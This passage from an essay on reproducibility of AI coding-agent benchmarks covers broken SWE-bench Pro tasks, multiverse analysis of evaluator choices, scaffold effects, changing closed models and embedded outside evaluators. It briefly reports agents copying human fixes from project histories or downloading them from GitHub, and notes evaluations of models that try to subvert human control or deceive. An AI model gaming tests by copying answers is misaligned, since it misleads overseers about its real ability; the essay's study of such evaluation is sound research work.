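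Keeping tasks private also limits what a team can share about its results. Deng and colleagues analyzed how agents fail only on the public set, to avoid leaking the commercial tasks. Testing a closed model also partly exposes a private task, because the evaluator has to send the issue text and parts of the code to the developer's servers. The evaluator can still keep the hidden tests and the human fix private.

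### Replacing tasks as they age

Some benchmarks keep adding new tasks because old ones leak into training data. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so an evaluator can test each model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench collect new GitHub issues in a similar way. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline and a benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 projects. The SWE-rebench developers also run their own leaderboard so that scores do not depend on each team's prompts and retries.

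This approach avoids much of the conflict between being open and preventing contamination. The makers can publish each task with its tests and all the agents' logs, because the next model will face different tasks. Outsiders can then check the tasks and the scores.

Changing the tasks over time makes scores from different months hard to compare. With 294 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points. If one model took the January test and another took the June test, a difference of up to 8 points could come from the choice of tasks alone. The evaluator can rerun the older model on the June tasks, but only if its developer still offers it.

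Automated collection may also let more faulty tasks through, since nobody reads each one closely. Chen and colleagues' experiment with disguised code suggests that familiarity with a project helps the model, so a new issue in an old project is only partly new to it. Drawing on 169 projects instead of 12 reduces the influence of any one project, but popular projects will still be in the training data.

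### What outsiders found by reading the tests

Keeping tests secret protects faulty ones as well as sound ones. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as suspicious. After AI agents examined these tasks in detail, a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A separate review, with five software engineers per task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, made about five months earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

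Dan and colleagues, one of whom had helped to build the benchmark, then repaired it. They changed 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the public set. This does not mean that 66% of the grades were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only the files that control the grading, often so that the evaluator runs only the relevant tests instead of the project's entire test suite. The more serious fault, and the main problem in 141 tasks, was a test that required something the instructions never mentioned.

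Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours repairing the 200 tasks that Dan and colleagues' audits had flagged, about two hours per task. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix had to solve the task from the new text. On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%, so faulty tasks probably caused many earlier failures. Remembering the public fixes may also have raised the models' scores, since Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models.

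All of this concerns the public set. Deng and colleagues had people check every task before release, but the check missed the faults that OpenAI later found. If 30% of the held-out and commercial tasks are also broken, there are about 340 faulty tasks that no outsider can examine. They could explain some of the low scores on the commercial set.

Open code and data have helped people find errors elsewhere in the same way, such as the mislabelled TypeScript files and the false claim of preregistration in *Nature Human Behaviour*. However, OpenAI's reviewers only needed to read the SWE-bench Pro tasks themselves, so their audit would have worked just as well if nobody else had access to the tasks.

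### Between open and secret

One compromise is to keep tasks private while they are in use and publish them afterwards, along with the tests, the human fixes and every saved patch. Outsiders can then recheck old scores and look for faulty tasks. Their corrections come too late for anyone who has already used those scores to choose a model, but the benchmark's owner has a reason to be careful because critics will eventually read everything. The owner can shorten the delay by retiring and replacing some tasks each year.

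Until the release, readers have to trust that the owner has not dropped or altered tasks. A cryptographic commitment removes the need for this trust. The owner adds a random number to each task file and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called a hash. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The owner publishes the hashes at the start and keeps the files and random numbers secret. When the owner releases them, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the tasks are the original ones.

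The codes also let outsiders audit a sample. Suppose the owner of 858 private tasks has published a code for each, and an outside group picks 50 of the codes at random. The owner has to reveal those 50 tasks and can't substitute better ones. If engineers find that 15 are broken, the share in the whole set is probably between 19% and 44%. This estimate is rough but would be enough to warn readers, and the audit uses up only 50 tasks. The codes can't show, though, whether the owner has secretly given the tasks to a developer.

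The owner could also hand the tasks to an independent custodian, which would run every model and let qualified critics read the tests under a confidentiality agreement. This would allow an audit like OpenAI's without putting the answers on the web. The custodian would have to admit critics it did not choose, including those who expect to find mistakes, or its audits would be no more convincing than the owner's. It would also need money for test runs and repairs, and if that came from the developers whose models it tests, it would have the same reason as any other evaluator to stay on good terms with them.

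## How far does a score depend on defensible choices by the evaluator?

Even a custodian with sound, private tasks has to choose a scaffold, a prompt, a token limit and a grading rule to test a model. Another competent evaluator might choose differently and get a different score from the same model on the same tasks. If the custodian publishes its settings, readers can see what it chose but not how much those choices affected the score. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis for the same problem. In this method, researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report the whole spread of results.

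### One dataset, 120 versions

Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed a published study on whether women's religious and political views change over the menstrual cycle. In its first sample, of 275 women, single women were less religious on fertile days and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

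To reach this result, the original researchers had to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, and who counts as single. They also had to decide whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or women who were unsure of their dates. Steegen and colleagues found 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 reasonable options for these choices, many of them in earlier papers by the same research group. That makes 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a significant result, about as many as expected on average if there were no effect.

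In a second, larger sample, 88 of 210 versions (42%) were significant. The results depended heavily on how women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. When Steegen and colleagues counted these women as being in a relationship, most versions showed no significant effect. A clearer question would have removed this choice, but preregistration would only have committed the researchers to one of the 210 versions, without showing how the other 209 turned out.

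In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) applied the method to a study Cassee had co-written. The original study found that code reviews in 685 GitHub projects involved less discussion after the projects adopted continuous integration, which tests every code change automatically. Only 6 of 3,072 versions of the analysis matched the original results.

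That figure makes the main claim look more fragile than it is, because a version counted as a match only if it agreed with the original on the direction and significance of all 12 estimates. All six matching versions used 45-day periods, whereas the original study used 30-day periods. For the number of general comments alone, about 20% of versions matched, which is still low.

### Many analysts, one question

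In a many-analysts study, several researchers independently analyse the same data in whatever way they think best. This shows which choices experts make, whereas a multiverse analysis can include combinations nobody would use.

The largest such study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, is part of the SCORE programme. Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the data for each claim to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. Where possible, Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, and 57% within 0.20.

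The analysts agreed more often on conclusions. In 74% of the reanalyses they reached the original conclusion, in 24% they found no effect or could not tell, and in 2% they found the opposite. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst supported the claim. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, five analysts would all agree only 22% of the time, so the disagreements must cluster in certain studies. Reanalyses supported the original conclusion more often for experiments than for observational studies, where analysts have more to decide. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to match the original result.

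These figures may be too favourable because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose original numbers they could not reproduce, and the analysts could read the original article before choosing a method.

### The choices in a code evaluation

An evaluator of coding agents faces at least seven choices with more than one defensible option. Trying another option means running the agent again for some choices, but only rescoring saved patches for others.

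| Choice | Two defensible options | What it takes to try the other option |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A minimal scaffold for every model, or the product that users buy | New attempts |
| Prompt | The issue text alone, or the issue text with advice on how to work | New attempts |
| Temperature | The developer's default, or a lower setting | New attempts |
| Step and token budget | A generous limit, or one that a typical user would pay for | Usually new attempts |
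| Attempts allowed | One, or the best of five | Rescoring, if the evaluator has saved five attempts |
| Tasks excluded | None, or those that look broken | Rescoring |
| Grading rule | Every test must pass, or partial credit | Rescoring |

The budget is a borderline case. If the scaffold saves the agent's patch after every step, the evaluator can grade the patch from step 50 to see what a 50-step limit would have produced. This works only if the agent is not told its limit. Epoch AI tells the model how many tokens it has left after every turn, so a model with a smaller budget might work differently from the start.

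### How much does the scaffold matter?

Published scores for the same model can differ widely between scaffolds, which many recent papers call harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold and 63.7% in its developer's scaffold. The gap is 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 points for Gemini 3 Pro. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher in its developer's scaffold than in another one. But these scores come from different evaluators, who may also have used different budgets or settings.

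Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed only the configuration of one scaffold. A coding agent fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, with files, test logs and error messages. In the control configuration, the attempt ended when the window was full. The other configuration shortened old command output to make room and interrupted the agent when it kept repeating a failing command. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, the agent solved 43 of 169 tasks in the control configuration and 72 in the other.

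With a window of 262,144 tokens, the control solved 102 tasks and the new configuration solved 101. The benefit of the new configuration therefore depended on the size of the window, which made a larger difference than the configuration did. Lewis ran each version only once, but in the comparison that showed the benefit, 34 tasks were solved only with the new configuration and 5 only with the control, which is hard to attribute to luck.

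Most evaluators give agents more room than this, and the effects they find are usually smaller. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent. On 445 other tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

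In one exception, the scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B. In another, it led one of them by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That was the largest gap among 21 comparisons on a set of only 45 tasks, so it was probably partly luck. On the other 445 tasks, the lead was under 2 points.

Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran three models in three scaffolds on their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the tasks in almost every scaffold, which left little room for a difference.

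Many of the large effects have mundane causes. Lewis's control ran out of space. Qwen3.8-27B lost points in OpenCode when its answers reached a length limit, because OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Readers could recognise such cases more easily if evaluators reported how many attempts hit a limit or crashed.

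Changing one thing at a time also helps. Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so readers cannot tell from the published record which change raised the scores. It did retest key models, and its main graph now leaves out the older scores so that readers do not compare results from two set-ups.

Costs can depend on the scaffold even when scores do not. In Vats and Golev (2026), *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates on 50 tasks differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Different ways of counting tokens may explain part of this, since the total for the scaffold that used the fewest works out at only about 750 per step. Liu and Han found that costs differed by anywhere from under 10% to a factor of three or four, depending on the model.

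### Prompts and the warning of 2024

One of the first warnings that research on language models might face its own replication crisis came from a study of prompts. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested five published prompting techniques on six models, using 750 reasoning questions they had checked by hand. An earlier paper had reported an average improvement of about 36% from one of these, adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, but Vaugrante and colleagues found no average improvement. Only one technique, repeating the question, clearly helped, and only with the two Llama 3 models.

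Another technique adds an emotional appeal to the prompt, such as "This is very important to my career". Its inventors in effect ran a small multiverse analysis by trying 11 phrases, then advertised an improvement of 115% based on the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the inventors' own figures over all 11 phrases, the improvement on the BIG-Bench tasks fell to 4.4%.

The failed replications do not prove the original findings false, because Vaugrante and colleagues used different questions and mostly newer models, some of which reason step by step without being told to. In later work, Angermeir and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five software engineering studies they managed to run, and Thomas and colleagues found that most of their manipulated results disappeared on the next model. Large differences between strong and weak models have held up much better than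 small gains from a prompt or a scaffold.

### Grading rules and task lists

Changing the grading rule can change a score even when the model's output stays the same. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, studied multiple-choice questions about images. One model, asked whether a part was defective, replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's official grader picked the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and marked the answer correct. The model Pixtral scored 65.6% under this rule and 44.4% when unclear answers counted as wrong. The rule made no difference for three models that always gave a clear letter.

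Graders that test coding agents' patches can also mishandle unusual output. In one SWE-bench Pro task, every correct patch has to update a data file that the hidden tests use. The old grader could not install its own version of a file that the agent had already edited, so it rejected the patch. According to Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this kind of fault. The repaired grader restores the files first, and none of the runs now fail for that reason.

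Partial credit can change the conclusion of a comparison as well as the score. Lewis also tested the two configurations with limited context on FeatureBench, a set of 183 harder tasks. The control solved 2 tasks and the new configuration solved 3, which suggests no difference. But the average share of target tests that passed rose from 10.5% to 19.6%, far more than chance would explain. Partial credit is therefore more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the scaffold helps at all, though counting only solved tasks is better for someone who wants finished features.

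Excluding tasks may change a score very little or a great deal. Epoch AI calculates that without the 16 tasks it leaves out of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard would have been 59.8% instead of 59.9%. The largest possible change is 3.2 points, which would occur if a model failed all 16 and solved everything else. When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data, one agent's score fell by 8.3 points.

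The mix of tasks can also affect which model ranks higher. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 open-weight models on questions from many existing benchmarks. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the one that did better on science questions did worse on art and sports. Something similar may happen with code. In Vats and Golev's experiment, the scaffold OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that required writing a new program, compared with 38% for each of its rivals, but OpenCode did best at fixing bugs. Each of these percentages is based on only 16 attempts, so chance could explain the difference.

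### Forty-eight versions of one comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare models A and B on SWE-bench Verified. She considers three scaffolds, two temperatures, two step budgets, two task lists (all 500 tasks or Epoch AI's 484) and two grading rules (all tests or partial credit). These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of the evaluation. If every version needed its own run of 500 tasks, she would need 24,000 attempts per model.

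She can avoid most of these attempts because only the scaffold, temperature and budget affect what the agent does. She needs only 12 runs, or 6,000 attempts, per model, and then scores each run in four ways. The comparison of A and B then costs about $5,100 instead of $20,400, assuming the token use that Bjarnason and colleagues measured and a price of a dollar per million tokens. If she can also grade the patches as they stood partway through the longer runs, she needs only six runs per model.

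Testing a long list of prompts would multiply the cost again. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a method for estimating the spread of scores over more than 100 prompts without trying every prompt on every question. The paper tested the method on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well it would work for long coding tasks.

The evaluator could report her results like this (the numbers are invented):

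| Scaffold | Versions in which A leads | Median lead of A | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scaffold | 13 of 16 | 1.9 points | −1.2 to 4.6 |
| Scaffold from A's developer | 16 of 16 | 5.0 points | 2.2 to 7.9 |
| Scaffold from B's developer | 5 of 16 | −1.4 points | −4.8 to 1.3 |
| All versions | 34 of 48 | 1.9 points | −4.8 to 7.9 |

The upper rows show that each model does best in its own developer's scaffold. This is more useful to a buyer than the bottom row, which alone would suggest that A is probably better. The evaluator should break down the scores in the same way by temperature, budget, task list and grading rule, and publish every task's result in every version so that readers can make their own selection.

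A leads in 34 of the 48 versions, but this 71% is not the probability that A is the better model. The versions are not independent, because each run supplies four of them. If the two models were equally good and rescoring never changed the leader, A would lead in at least 36 of the 48 versions about 7% of the time.

### Noise in every version

Scores also vary between identical runs, and a multiverse with one run per version mixes this variation with the effects of the evaluator's choices. Suppose A is truly 2 points better in every version, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as they typically did in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments. A would then lead in only about 83% of versions, and its lead would typically range over about 7 points across the 12 pairs of runs. A reader could easily mistake this random variation for an effect of the scaffold or the temperature.

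The evaluator can tell the two apart by repeating some versions without changing anything, as Liu and Han did. If A's lead varies no more between versions than between repeated runs, there is no evidence that the choices matter. Otherwise, she can spend the rest of her budget on the choice that seems to matter most.

In this example, A's average lead over the 12 runs has a standard error of about 0.6 points, the same as if the evaluator had run a single version 12 times. Using different versions also gives her a chance to notice when a result holds in only one scaffold.

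### Which choices belong in the multiverse?

An evaluator can make a real difference look doubtful by adding poor options. Suppose A leads by 4 points at the default temperature, but a temperature of zero harms both models so much that they score the same. With the same noise as before, A would lead in about 97% of the versions at the default temperature but only about 74% of all versions. If nobody uses these models at a temperature of zero, 97% is the relevant figure.

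Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn psychologists about this problem in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) shows how much the choice of versions can matter. It re-examines three well-known multiverse analyses and keeps only the versions that fit a causal account someone is prepared to defend. One finding still looked fragile. In another analysis, the instability came from versions that no such account supported. In the third, a finding that had seemed fragile no longer did.

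Some options in code evaluation are easy to reject. When Liu and Han gave agents access to the web, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the human fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. An evaluation that allows open network access on old public issues measures the ability to find the answer, even though such access may be realistic for a working programmer. Liu and Han discarded these runs.

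Other cases are harder. A's developer may argue that a minimal scaffold is unfair to a model trained to use better tools, and B's developer may reply that buyers want to compare models under the same conditions. Each is right for a different purpose, so the analysis should include both scaffolds. Steegen and colleagues likewise recommend including every plausible option, not just the most plausible one.

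Choosing which options to include also creates a new opportunity for p-hacking. An evaluator who prefers A could include three scaffolds that suit A and one that suits B, and report that A wins in most versions. An evaluator can guard against this suspicion by registering the options and the reasons for them before the runs, or by letting each developer propose one scaffold.

Even a fair list cannot reveal an error that all the versions share. If contamination adds 8 points to A's score in every version, the spread stays the same and A's lead appears robust. Lewis acknowledges a related limit, since both configurations used the same model and therefore the same memory of the benchmark. The evaluator could add a task list of issues newer than both models and see whether A's lead shrinks. For a closed model, she has to trust the developer's stated training cutoff.

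## What can be checked when the model is closed and keeps changing?

Outsiders have to take a closed model's training cutoff on trust. They also can't read the training data or see every setting on the server, and the developer can change or withdraw the model during a study. Each obstacle rules out some checks but leaves others possible.

| Obstacle | What outsiders can't do | What they can still do |
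|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed training data | Search it for the benchmark's tasks | Repeat the test, or use tasks that appeared after the model's release |
| Hidden settings and routing | Repeat a run under identical conditions, or say why two runs differ | Run the test many times and compare averages |
| Changes behind an unchanged name | Replicate a claim about the earlier version | Regrade saved output, or test the new version |
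| Withdrawal | Collect any new output from the model | Regrade saved output, or test the claim on other models |

Hidden routing is easy to overlook because the model's name and weights stay the same. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the fault affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. An evaluator who ran a benchmark that day and again in October could not have told from the scores why they differed.

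Open-weight models have the same problem when somebody else hosts them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent program and the name of every model in their flight-delay study, but the hosting services chose which build of each model to run, and nobody recorded it. The measured variation between identical runs therefore includes the effects of any changes the hosts made between them.

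### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of how a model can change while its product name stays the same. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

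Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote the paper on leakage, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023). All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100%. They also tested composite numbers and concluded that the March version of GPT-4 usually guessed "prime" and the June version usually guessed "composite". In their view, the model's behaviour had changed, but the test did not show that it had lost an ability.

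The drop on the programming problems came from formatting. The June version put markers around its code to format it for display on a web page, and the grader ran the markers as part of the code. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed them, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version's score stayed at 52%. The June version may therefore have been better at programming, although a difference of nine problems out of 50 could be partly luck.

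Their revised prime-number test used equal numbers of primes and composites, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, no better than guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version's tendency to skip the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for. Whether this counts as lost ability depends on whether a different prompt would have restored the working.

Anyone with the saved answers could settle the question about code by removing the markers. The question about primes needed new answers, which researchers could collect only because OpenAI still offered both versions.

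### What developers promise about versions

Developers now sell many models as dated snapshots. The name `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` refers to one version, while `gpt-5-mini` is an alias that OpenAI can redirect to another version. Anthropic has stated in its documentation that a snapshot with a given date does not change. A snapshot fixes the weights, but the service around them can still vary, as it did during the fault of August 2025.

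Aliases confuse even regular customers. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asks whether `gpt-5-mini` will keep working after its snapshot shuts down, and which model it will then refer to. In another thread, *Deprecation notice*, a user points out that OpenAI's list of models due to shut down included the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it. A paper that gives only an alias has the same problem as the translation study that named its model only as GPT-4.

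In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail, though cloud platforms that resell the model may retire it on different dates. An apparently older version of the page, titled *Model Deprecations*, promised six months' notice and guaranteed that a model would be available for at least a year after launch. In practice, Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release.

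OpenAI emails affected customers and publishes a shutdown date for each model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows six months' notice for several image models, while customers who used `chatgpt-4o-latest` got three. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name.

These periods are short for academic research. Sixty days is less than the 76 days MSR 2027 takes to decide on a registered plan. A reader who doubts a published result may find that the model became unavailable before the paper came out.

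Withdrawal of a model need not be permanent. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again in some form. It retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Reopening an old model for a week each year would cost much less than serving it continuously, and would let researchers repeat disputed experiments.

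### Is a result on a vanished model worth anything?

One view is that a result from a closed, changing model describes the model only at one date and adds little to cumulative knowledge. If a paper reports that a prompt raised GPT-4's score by 3 points, and that version of GPT-4 is no longer available, other researchers can't correct the finding or build on it with confidence. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) takes a similar position. It treats replicability as a more pressing reason to choose a model than benchmark scores, and advises researchers to start with small, open models.

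The opposing view is that researchers do not need the original model to test their claims. Psychologists cannot retest the students who took part in a 1990 experiment as they were then, but they can test the same claims on other people, because the claims concern people in general. Similarly, a claim that a checking step helps coding agents concerns a method and a class of models. Researchers can test it on whatever models exist at the time, provided they sample models as psychologists sample people.

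Psychologists learned to apply this reasoning to an experiment's materials as well as its participants. Suppose a psychologist finds that 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If those nouns are unusually familiar, testing another 500 people on the same words will confirm the difference, but the difference may not hold for other nouns and verbs. Clark (1973) argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* that researchers who want to draw conclusions about language must allow for variation between words as well as between people.

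He recommended a test that combines two F ratios, which compare an effect with the variation expected by chance. F₁ uses the variation between participants and F₂ the variation between words. The combined value is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 3, min F′ is 2.4. Doubling F₁ by testing more people raises min F′ only to 2.7. It can't exceed 3 however many people are tested, so stronger evidence than that requires more words.

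*The Generalizability Crisis* (Yarkoni, 2022) extended the argument to everything else a study holds constant, such as the task, the experimenter and the location. One of its examples is a replication project in which about 30 laboratories tested whether describing a robber's face makes a witness worse at recognising it. All of them showed the same video. The project measured the effect precisely for that video, but could not show how much it varies between faces.

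An evaluation of two scaffolds on one model has this flaw. If a team tests m models and runs each scaffold r times on each of them, then

variance of the average gain = (variance of the gain between models) / m + 2s² / (m × r)

where s is the standard deviation between identical runs. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose s is 1.5 points and the true gain varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the team ran each scaffold 100 times on one model, it would calculate a standard error of 0.2 points. That is correct for this model, but the standard error is 3.0 points if the result is used to estimate the average gain across models. Running each scaffold once on each of ten models would reduce that standard error to 1.2 points with a tenth as many runs.

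The team with one model can't discover that it has this problem, because data from a single model can't show how the gain varies between models. Dan and colleagues compared scaffolds on three models and found that the variation can be large. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched three agent programs to a larger model, one of them, pi, gained more than twice as much as either of the others.

Models are a poor sample in some respects, because no one draws them at random and models from one developer share training data and methods. Suppose a team tests 20 models, five from each of four developers, and half of the variation in the gain is between developers. The 20 models then provide about as much information as 6.7 independent ones (20 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)). Next year's models may also differ from all of this year's, and no analysis of existing models can rule that out. A team can test this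 directly by registering the comparison for a model that does not yet exist, though only one model at a time.

The second view is more convincing for research on methods, but most published comparisons use too few models to benefit from it. It doesn't help with release documents, which make claims about a single product. Once that product is no longer available, its score is indeed a dated snapshot, although a series of such scores from one unchanged set-up can still show how fast models improve.

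### Open-weight baselines

Researchers who save an open-weight model and the software that runs it can repeat an experiment years later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, said reproducing a test may require access to the weights.

Researchers have already used this kind of access to find mistakes. Stoltz and colleagues describe how another team re-examined seven papers which claimed that reinforcement learning, a training method, had improved models' reasoning. That team found that the papers had understated the models' scores before the training, so the apparent gains were unreliable. Outsiders can check these starting scores as long as someone keeps the original weights.

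Renting an open-weight model from a host is less reliable than running a saved copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the output of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models with output from the published weights. For 11 of the services, the output differed from that of the published weights by more than chance would explain. Such differences may arise when a host stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory.

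Open-weight models have often been weaker than the best closed ones. On Raghavendra and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 38.9%, while GLM 5, the best open-weight model they tested, scored 24.0% in the same minimal scaffold. The gap is sometimes much smaller. A later version, GLM-5.3, came close to Claude Opus 5 on the repaired SWE-bench Pro, though that test is so easy that it can hide differences between strong models.

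A baseline model's weakness matters if the method being tested helps weak and strong models differently. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment in which a planning step made weaker models more accurate but mainly saved money with stronger ones. A team that tested planning only on a small open-weight model might expect accuracy gains that users of a frontier model would not get. The baseline that Baltes and colleagues recommend is therefore best used alongside a study's closed models.

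Contamination is often as hard to rule out in open-weight models as in closed ones, because few open-weight developers disclose their training data. Some groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish training materials. Researchers can search these for benchmark tasks, as Wu and colleagues did to check their contamination detector.

### What saved output can settle

Evaluators can still regrade saved patches and search saved session traces for signs of copying after the model that produced them is no longer available.

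Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka saved every program their agents delivered. This let them score the programs again later, without rerunning any agent, on a million flights from 2007, a year after the flights in the original test. The programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code. The benefit of the larger model also shrank, and pi's unusually large gain no longer stood out clearly from the others.

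But an archive can't show what the model would have done with a different prompt, a larger budget or a new task. A critic who suspects memorisation would want to test the agent on new issues, which is impossible once the model has been withdrawn.

Traces can also be incomplete because developers often hide a model's full reasoning from customers, who then can't save it. The evaluation group Transluce had to negotiate special access to see the full reasoning of a few OpenAI models.

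### Developers' own screens and independent reruns

Some developers check for contamination themselves. In its release post for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that its memorisation screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems, and that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. Without that exclusion, contamination of the flagged problems could have explained the improvement.

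Excluding the flagged tasks is a better check on the difference between the two models' scores than on the size of either score. If both models remember fixes that the screen misses, both scores will still be too high, and the difference between them will be almost unchanged.

A screen can also make a score too low. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, and a screen flags 60 of its successful patches because they closely resemble the human fix. Excluding those tasks lowers the score from 80% to 340/440, or 77%, even if the model copied none of the fixes. Developers should therefore publish the list of flagged tasks, the rule for flagging them and the scores at several thresholds, so that others can repeat the calculation.

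Independent reruns can reveal that a developer reported only the best of several runs or tested a version that customers cannot buy. But they do not remove errors from contamination, and they must be done while the model is still available.

Regular reruns can also show when a model has changed but kept the same name. If single runs vary by 1.5 points, two runs before a suspected change and two after it are enough to detect a shift of about 5 points. Two full runs on SWE-bench Verified would cost roughly $430 at a dollar per million tokens. A cheaper check is to send the model a few short prompts many times and compare the answers with earlier ones. This can show that the output has changed, but the evaluator still has to rerun the benchmark to find out whether the score has changed too.

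### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators into their offices, where some could see material that no customer sees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that the team has six people and that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can remove information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them.

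This is an improvement on earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own document, and the company had the right to block publication. It did not block publication or remove anything.

Readers must still take much on trust under the new terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how much was removed, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

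OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
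- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. It accepts no payment and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.
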